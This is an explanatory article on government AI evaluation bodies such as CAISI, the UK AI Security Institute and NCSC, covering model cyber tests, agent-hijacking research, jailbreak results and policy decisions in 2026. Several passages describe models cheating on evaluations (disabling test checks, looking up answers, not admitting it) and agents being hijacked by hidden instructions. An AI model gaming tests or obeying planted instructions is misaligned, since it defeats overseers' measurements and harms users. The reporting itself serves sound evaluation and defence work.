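# Government bodies for AI standards and for anticipating AI-enabled threats

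## What AI standards centres and threat-assessment offices are

An AI standards centre is a government body that develops ways to measure AI systems, tests models and helps write technical standards. It usually has no power to compel anyone. Examples are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A threat-assessment office is a government unit that judges who could cause what harm, by what means and how soon, and reports to decision-makers. An example is the assessment team of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that helps British organisations defend their computers.

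An AI standards centre produces measurements, test methods and guidance for AI systems. A threat-assessment office assesses who might do harm, by what means, how likely it is and when. Budgets vary considerably even among standards centres. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Governments began founding AI standards centres around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK and the US announced theirs that week, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024. An international network of these institutes first met in November 2024, in San Francisco. Most had "safety" in their names, and several soon dropped it. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. In June 2025 the US commerce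 secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The international network now has "Measurement, Evaluation, and Science" in its title, and in May 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the name of its industry consortium (ANSI, *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, 2026). In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). Some of the work continued through these name changes. The American and British institutes jointly tested a model before its release when both still had "safety" in their titles, and they tested another together in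 July 2026.

### One model, two kinds of report

That July test shows how a standards centre responds when a model becomes able to find software flaws and write exploits, which are code that uses those flaws to break into systems. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Anyone who downloads the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, can run it outside the developer's control. CAISI and AISI published their findings on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

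NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) consists mostly of scores. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also put Kimi K3 into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten.

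The testers acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also reported that the way the model was hosted let them run only some of their cyber tests, so their estimate of its overall ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. Still, officials and security teams wondering whether the coming release of the weights was an emergency had a usable answer within a week. The model was worse than the best American models but better than anything else free to download.

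Guidance is much slower to produce. In November 2026 CAISI published a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invited comments for three months, until 22 February 2027, and a final text can only come after that.

A threat-assessment office starts by considering the attackers. For NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, analysts combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The report does not name or score any models. It concluded that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from the use of AI to find and exploit flaws, and then assessed attackers by skill. Only states with money, good training data and expertise would get the full benefit in advanced operations.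 Skilled criminals would try to bypass existing models' safeguards and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help novices, though from a low base. The time between a flaw being disclosed and first being exploited had already shrunk to days, and AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further.

Each of those probability phrases stands for a fixed range on a scale that British intelligence analysts share, so readers should all take "highly likely" to mean the same thing. NCSC wrote for policymakers and for organisations of every size, and looked about two years ahead, which is long enough to replace old systems or change how quickly an organisation installs security fixes. Some warnings cover a shorter period. On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of higher risk over the "coming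 months", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

Neither kind of document can replace the other. Kimi K3's 32% result did not show whether a criminal gang would find the model worth using, and a security team could not use NCSC's judgements to compare two models.

### Measurement, standard, threat and risk

A measurement is a figure from a repeatable procedure, such as Kimi K3's score on ExploitBench, ideally reported with its uncertainty. A capability evaluation is the whole structured test that produces such figures, from choosing the tasks and giving the model tools and a set amount of computation to interpreting the results.

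A standard is an agreed technical method or requirement. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. NIST lists terminology and test methods among the most urgent subjects for AI standards, but there is not much yet to standardise. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A centre's guidance can later become a standard. In 2025 NCSC announced that the code of practice on AI security it had written with the UK's science and technology department would form the basis of a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute.

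Security analysts use "threat" to mean someone with both the intent and the means to do harm. Richard Horne, NCSC's chief executive, judged in November 2026 that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against critical British infrastructure and is the state best placed to do it, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Risk also depends on how exposed the target is and how bad the damage would be. A gang with an exploit-writing model poses the same threat to two hospitals, but the hospital that has not installed its security updates is at greater risk.

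Forecasting a capability differs from forecasting its use. A capability forecast is about what a model will be able to do by some date, and analysts mostly extrapolate it from a series of test results. A forecast of use is about what people will do with the capability, which depends on their aims, skill and money, and on whether an easier method is available. NCSC wrote in its 2026 annual review that China, Russia and other states will highly likely make routine use of AI in cyber operations by 2028, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. This is a forecast of use, so no benchmark could settle it.

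What AI models can do may differ for years from what attackers do. By the summer of 2026, several models could complete the simulated network attack on their own. Yet Constantin also reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the twelve months to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Attackers may still have used AI, since a model can write a phishing message, but the figure suggests that they mostly applied new abilities to old methods. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase the speed and scale at which they work.

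### What developers know and governments do not

AI standards centres and threat-assessment offices both address the same problem, which is that developers know more about their models than governments do. A company can study a model before anyone outside has heard of it, and can run it with the safeguards off. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, that the government is trying to catch up, and that voluntary sharing will probably fall short as companies have more to lose from being open. CNAS adds that companies lack national security expertise and have little commercial reason to acquire it. A developer may know that its model can write exploits, for example, but not which foreign intelligence service is looking for one.

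Officials who cannot test AI models themselves have to pass on what others tell them. In April 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) warned organisations about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), CSA wrote that these models could "reportedly" cut the work of finding and exploiting flaws from months to hours. The hedge was honest, but it gave readers no way to judge the claim.

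Developers' own figures can mislead, too. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published results showing its V4 Pro model about level with American models two months older. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the lag at about eight months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, including some that were not public and so were harder to train for.

To combine results from many tests CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners developed for comparing students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

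σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the passes and failures, and reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. On a task that one model solves half the time, a model 200 points stronger succeeds three times in four. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models DeepSeek V4 had seemed to match, scored 999.

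CAISI's eight-month figure is an average over five fields, from mathematics to software engineering. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, AISI found the same DeepSeek model comparable to one released five months earlier. The two figures need not conflict, since they cover different tasks, but anyone who quotes a single "lag" should say which tasks it covers.

Test results and threat assessments both go out of date quickly. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by six to ten months; in 2026 the gap for the two models it reported was four to five months. Half a year after a test report on the best closed model, anyone may therefore be able to download a model with similar cyber ability. NCSC published its threat assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028, in November 2026, and within weeks followed it with a blog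 post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

How much of the gap a government can close depends on its access. It can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud computers of its own choosing. To test a closed model, it needs the developer's help, especially if it wants the safeguards off, as they were for the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison. Developers usually give that help under voluntary agreements, which they can revoke. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed going further, with regular government interviews of developers' staff, auditors inside the companies, and a unit to forecast security-relevant capabilities and alert national security advisers.

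### Regulators, intelligence agencies, funders and private evaluators

Several neighbouring kinds of organisation do some of the same things.

| Kind of body | Main product | Power over AI developers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standards centre | Measurements, test methods, guidance | Usually none | CAISI, AISI |
| Threat-assessment office | Judgements about actors, means, likelihood and timing | None | NCSC's assessment team |
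| Regulator | Binding rules and their enforcement | Legal | The EU AI Office |
| Intelligence agency | Secret information and analysis of it | Varies by country | GCHQ |
| Research funder | Grants | Conditions on its grants | US National Science Foundation |
| Private evaluator | Tests and benchmarks | Only what a contract gives it | ARC Prize Foundation |

A regulator may run tests much like a standards centre's. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. ABC News contrasted this with AI, where companies submit to testing by choice. The distinction becomes less clear once somebody attaches consequences to a centre's results. NIST announced that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI systems at the purchasing stage. A developer could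 then lose a sale over a bad result without any law being involved. CNAS urged the White House science office to plan with CAISI for mandatory testing, in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. If testing became mandatory, CAISI's testers might do the same work as before, but developers would have far more reason to dispute the method. It is probably most workable to call a body a regulator if it decides what developers must do and can punish refusal, and a standards centre if it only supplies scores for others to act on. The EU AI Office is a regulator by this definition, although it also evaluates models.

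Threat-assessment offices are harder to distinguish from intelligence agencies, because NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Tech Monitor reported that the minister who presented the May 2025 assessment described this as "declassifying an intelligence assessment". The two kinds of body have to be distinguished by what they do. An intelligence agency collects secrets, while a threat-assessment office uses secrets and public knowledge to form a judgement that people outside it can act on. NCSC's code of practice shows that one organisation can do both this and the work of a standards centre.

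An agency may also test models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's mandate as leading "unclassified" evaluations and working with the intelligence agencies on methods, which leaves room for classified tests elsewhere. Classified tests might use the same tasks and be just as good, but an agency that keeps its methods and results secret is not acting as a standards centre, because outside laboratories cannot repeat its tests and developers cannot adopt them.

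NSF's *Super Intelligence* presents the National Science Foundation as a major federal funder of AI research. The foundation pays scientists to do research but does not issue their findings as the government's own. Private evaluators and universities build many of the tests that governments rely on. ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University, and one of the non-public tests in the DeepSeek evaluation came from the ARC Prize Foundation. However, these organisations have no routine access to classified intelligence, and no official has to answer for what they publish.

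## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit inside NIST. NIST had long helped industry agree on voluntary standards and had no power to regulate AI, so developers risked little by working with it. The leading companies had agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the Biden administration's testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By early 2025 the institute had tested an unreleased model with its British counterpart, released two drafts of its own guidelines for comment, and published its first experiments on hijacking AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks for a user.

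CAISI still does all of these things. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute under its new name in June 2025, he mainly changed the purpose of its work. NIST's published mandate for CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate also adds comparing American and adversary systems, tracking how widely people use foreign ones, and searching them for back doors and foreign influence. CAISI must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

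In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: two on the spread of American AI at home and abroad, one on competition with China, and two on security. An office that both promotes and measures American AI has a conflict of interest, at least in principle.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a month after the name change. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. CAISI is responsible for some of these, and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory or several agencies together are responsible for others. NIST sorted the main ones into three kinds and reported on progress in March 2026.

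| Kind of task | What the plan asks for | Progress by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Develop the science of measuring AI; maintain evaluations for national security; study Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish as appropriate; consider turning a deepfake evaluation programme into a guideline and benchmark | Cyber, chemical and biological tests running; DeepSeek report published; first deepfake test kit due in September |
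| Guidelines and standards | Create standards for high-security AI data centres; help federal agencies run their own evaluations; remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI risk framework | Data-centre standard at the planning stage; draft evaluation guidelines out for comment; revised framework still to come |
| Meetings and partnerships | Bring agencies together at least twice a year to share evaluation methods; speed up standards in fields such as health care and energy, and measure productivity gains there; use NIST's AI consortium to develop new measurements | Webinars with over 1,000 registrants each; round tables planned on health care, finance and education; consortium under revision |

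The plan directs CAISI to publish its findings on Chinese models. NIST's summary includes no such instruction for American models, and CAISI's arrangements with American developers make publishing findings on those models even harder.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's work on a closed model starts with a voluntary memorandum of understanding with the developer. The developer gives CAISI access to the model before and after release and waives the terms of service that forbid attacking it. CAISI shares the results in confidence so that the developer can improve its safeguards. In March 2026 NIST counted three such memoranda with frontier developers, in addition to CAISI's memoranda with AISI and the General Services Administration.

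Two months later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. The removal made it harder for outsiders to see which companies had promised what. It did not itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

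CAISI then chooses its tests, using automated benchmarks for general abilities such as software engineering and mathematics. For dangerous abilities, it draws on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, a task force that it set up and chairs. The other members are the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Their specialists can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen, for example, would really help someone, which a software tester could not. The task force passes its findings to national security agencies for their own use.

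CAISI decides which safeguards, if any, to switch off based on what it is testing. In the summer of 2026, it tried to find the most that three American models could do by running them without the filters that developers place around a model. It left in place the refusals the models had learned in training, so the scores may be lower than they would be with those removed too. To test safeguards, CAISI used the publicly available versions, including their filters.

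CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. It first repeats a few of the developer's published tests. If the results match, a low score on a later test is probably not caused by CAISI's set-up. CAISI also uses the developer's recommended settings. For the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, it used a prompt that Z.ai had written, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

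CAISI therefore publishes detailed reports on Chinese models but gives most of its findings about American models privately to the companies that made them. As a result, there is little public evidence to show whether CAISI has made American models safer. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI, and none to CAISI, in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. This is weak evidence about CAISI's effect, because companies choose whom to credit and CAISI reports to them in confidence.

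### Agent security and shared benchmarks

Much of CAISI's own research is on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or document, and an agent that reads it while working for someone else may follow it. To study this, CAISI built a copy of an office software suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then hid attacks in the files and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's task.

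Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks makes it look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. CAISI therefore wrote an evolutionary search program that tries candidate attacks and develops the promising ones further. CAISI counts how many attempts the program needs before an attack succeeds, which lets it compare how much work it takes to break into an American and a Chinese model.

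Guidance has come more slowly. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public which security risks are specific to agents, which defences work, and how to test and constrain agents in real use, MeriTalk reported. About 400 submissions arrived, and a workshop on how agents use tools followed. In March NIST said guidelines were upcoming on agent security and on how developers can prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. By early December neither set of guidelines was on NIST's list of the centre's publications.

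CAISI works on some benchmarks with outside organisations under research and data agreements. Its partners include the non-profit AI evaluator METR, the think tank RAND, the company Scale AI and several universities. More than 290 organisations also take part through NIST's consortium. CAISI receives private test questions and data on how AI is spreading, and may share the benchmarks it has improved.

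DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026, came out of such an agreement. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), CAISI chose chemistry, experts collected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and Scale's researchers did not find the higher refusal rate they had expected for questions with high risk and low benefit.

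Scale has kept the questions private. The results show officials which models contain knowledge of dangerous chemistry and how readily they share it. They do not measure uplift, the subject of CAISI's November draft, because that requires a comparison between people. The benchmark, the first product of Scale's partnership with the institute, was also slow to arrive, coming twenty months after the partnership was announced in February 2025. Scale told FedScoop that it could easily repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, but it sells testing and has a commercial interest in making that claim.

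### What three evaluations found

CAISI published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models on 30 September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
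- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
- With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
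- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives.

The hijacking result was probably the most useful to policymakers, because an agency considering whether to give a DeepSeek agent access to its email now had measured evidence against doing so. The gap in the jailbreak figures matters less than it appears to, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards altogether.

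Lutnick concluded more broadly that "American AI dominates". On cost, at least, this did not last. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro seven months later, and NIST reported that the Chinese model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this result, which is some evidence that its duty to promote American AI had not yet distorted its measurements.

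GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
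| CTF-Archive Diamond (cyber puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test no longer separates the models, but PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, does. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it did clearly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. Scores also vary with test conditions. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published two weeks after CAISI finished evaluating GLM-5.2, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little.

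CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of thirty requests with an openly criminal purpose, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit development tasks without saying that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. None of the 31 published hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. The model appeared to resist the evolutionary search for longer than other open-weight models, though less well than the American closed ones.

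A policymaker could conclude that defenders had only about four months to prepare, in line with AISI's findings, and that GLM-5.2's refusals would not give them more time, because users can remove them. The hijacking results also show that the DeepSeek report can't be generalized to all Chinese models. As a class, they were no longer easy to hijack, so a rule for government buyers would do better to require a hijacking test than to exclude models by country.

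Both reports assume that a model which passes a test has done what the test was meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, checked this assumption by building a tool to search the records of CAISI's past tests for cheating. They defined cheating as solving a task in a way that makes the measurement invalid. Some models had looked up answers on the internet. Others had disabled the checks in a coding test, or crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it.

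On two well-known benchmarks, the cyber test Cybench and the software test SWE-bench Verified, the tool found successful cheating in at most 0.3% of the records for each method. On an internal cyber benchmark, the share was 4.8%. These figures are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. In CAISI's detailed results, only two of the tested models found Cybench answers online, OpenAI's GPT-5 in three cases and its o3 in one.

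CAISI reports margins of error of about one to three percentage points for most of its cyber scores, and cheating on the scale seen in the internal benchmark is larger than that. An official choosing between two models a few points apart should therefore ask whether anyone has read the transcripts. Hamin and Edelman recommend reading them, writing clearer rules into the prompts, and leaving fewer loopholes in the tasks. The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026, AISI wrote that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked, as CyberScoop reported.

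### Staff and money

Figures for CAISI's budget differ mostly because they cover different things. The regular allocation is $10 million a year. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 adds half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is to spend over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Another figure in circulation, $30 million, is the total since CAISI's founding and roughly equals three years at $10 million. Still larger figures include other work at NIST.

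Comparisons with Britain look inconsistent for the same reason. ABC News reports that CAISI has an eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer writes that AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two outlets are using about the same British budget but different American ones. The $10 million figure is safer for planning because the loan runs out.

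Staff numbers are harder to establish. NIST's March briefing names CAISI's chief of staff but gives neither a headcount nor a budget. In it, NIST asks the advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. Transformer puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which suggests that CAISI is shorter of money than of people. It also rates CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions and is now CAISI's head of AI safety.

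### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that The Hill gave the same reason. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason, though one report said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also been CAISI's acting director.

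CAISI lost influence to the security agencies between these two departures. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directed the Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and to decide how powerful a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Around the same time, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

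Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office. Budd (2026) accepted that NSA's expertise was needed but argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses off unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside NSA and publish "to the extent possible". In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and did not name CAISI among the agencies involved. CAISI also played only a marginal part in the decisions about Anthropic's Mythos model. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

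The halt was only partial, however. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story and nine days after finishing the work. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. NIST's list also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in mid-August, followed by guidance on AI incidents in October and the draft on uplift in November. The statement carried by ABC News on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too sweeping.

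All three models that CAISI has publicly assessed since June are Chinese. The order may have covered only American models, or the White House may have relaxed it after the complaints. It is unclear from the record which is true, because CAISI's two DeepSeek reports from before June were also about Chinese models. As of early December, the list included no model assessment later than that of GLM-5.3, although developers had released several important models in the autumn.

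The October guidance is the clearest sign that CAISI still has a role beside the security agencies. CAISI wrote it with NSA and CISA, which is close to what Budd had asked for. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers AI agents that get past their operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody told them to take. It excludes agents hijacked by an outsider, because they are following the outsider's instructions.

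The three agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting. They advise developers to give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and assume that it will often find and exploit weaknesses in the system around it. They also advise developers to have a way to shut an agent down quickly, check that containment works before restarting it, and notify the government of incidents. The subject goes beyond the short list of risks in CAISI's mandate, which suggests that the change of name in 2025 did not stop the centre from working on how to control AI.

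### A new name and a line to the White House

The second renaming followed an executive order that directed the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The new name was in use by 16 October, when the incident guidance appeared. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one brought no obvious change in the center's work. NIST's page under the new name still lists testing, voluntary agreements and standards as the center's tasks.

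The centre's place in government may have changed more. Trump had also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement is less certain than the resignations or the publications, because the former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

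Critics cited by ABC News fear that the White House could tone down findings, even on bioweapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. The White House had already removed a director and reportedly stopped publications in the spring and summer. This supports the critics' worry and shows that CAISI's formal position inside the Commerce Department had given it little protection. An informal line would make such interference easier, and harder for outsiders to notice.

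Others see a chance for more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's main weakness in 2026 was that decision-makers could ignore it. Transformer points out that no agency or company is legally required to listen to the centre, so its influence depends on who chooses to. Test results that reach the president's advisers before a decision can affect that decision, even if nobody else reads them.

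The two readings are compatible, since CAISI could well gain influence and lose independence at the same time. Officials inside the White House might be better off as a result. Companies, foreign governments and the public would be worse off, because they can rely on CAISI's figures only if they believe it would also publish unwelcome ones. It did so in May, when it reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than its American equivalent. A critical report on a leading American model would be stronger evidence of its independence, but CAISI has not published one since the new arrangement began.

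In early December, CAISI was still operating and was taking comments on its draft on uplift. It had no permanent director as of the last report, in November. Its duties are not set by statute, so an administration can change them without congressional approval, as Lutnick did in 2025.

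## Who assessed and who decided on Claude Mythos in Washington

In the spring and summer of 2026, the US government had to decide how to handle AI models that find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The first was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which reportedly had similar abilities, was close behind. CAISI and NSA examined these models, but more senior officials made the main decisions, sometimes within hours.

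| Date (2026) | Event | Who had technical findings | Legal authority | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | Anthropic | Anthropic needed no approval | Anthropic |
| April | Agencies seek access | Anthropic, NSA and reportedly CAISI | Access depended on agreement | Anthropic, in talks with the White House and Treasury |
| 12 June | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic, Amazon, NSA and reportedly CAISI | Commerce Department, on disputed grounds | Commerce Secretary Lutnick, at President Trump's direction |
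| 25–26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, which had shown the model to the White House | Officials made a request, not an order | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| 26 June–1 July | Commerce eases and then lifts the controls | Anthropic, CAISI and NSA | Commerce Department | Lutnick, after other agency heads agreed |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone | OpenAI and CAISI | OpenAI needed no approval | OpenAI, after talks with officials |

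### April: banks warned, agencies without access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

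On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the danger and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Three days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own plan, and no law required it to wait for officials.

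Government agencies had uneven access to Mythos. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, still did not have the model two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. NSA was already using it, although the Defense Department, to which NSA belongs, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to stop defense contractors from using the company's products.

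It is unclear why CISA was not given access to Mythos. It had lost more than a third of its staff, which may have slowed it down. CISA could have learned how capable the model was from CAISI's test results, but it could not have used those results to search its own networks for flaws, which is what the organisations with access mostly used Mythos to do.

### How the June order works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of argument within the administration about how strict and how mandatory the testing should be. According to the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process for new models has three stages:

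1. The Treasury, NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult several other offices, including NIST.
2. NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models". The director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not have to consult NIST or CAISI.
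3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It may also choose those partners together with the government.

A developer can ask for a designation while its model is still in development. The order attaches no duties to the designation and does not authorise anyone to require a licence before release. It also directs CISA to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This addressed a problem from April, when CISA was responsible for helping these organisations but had no access itself.

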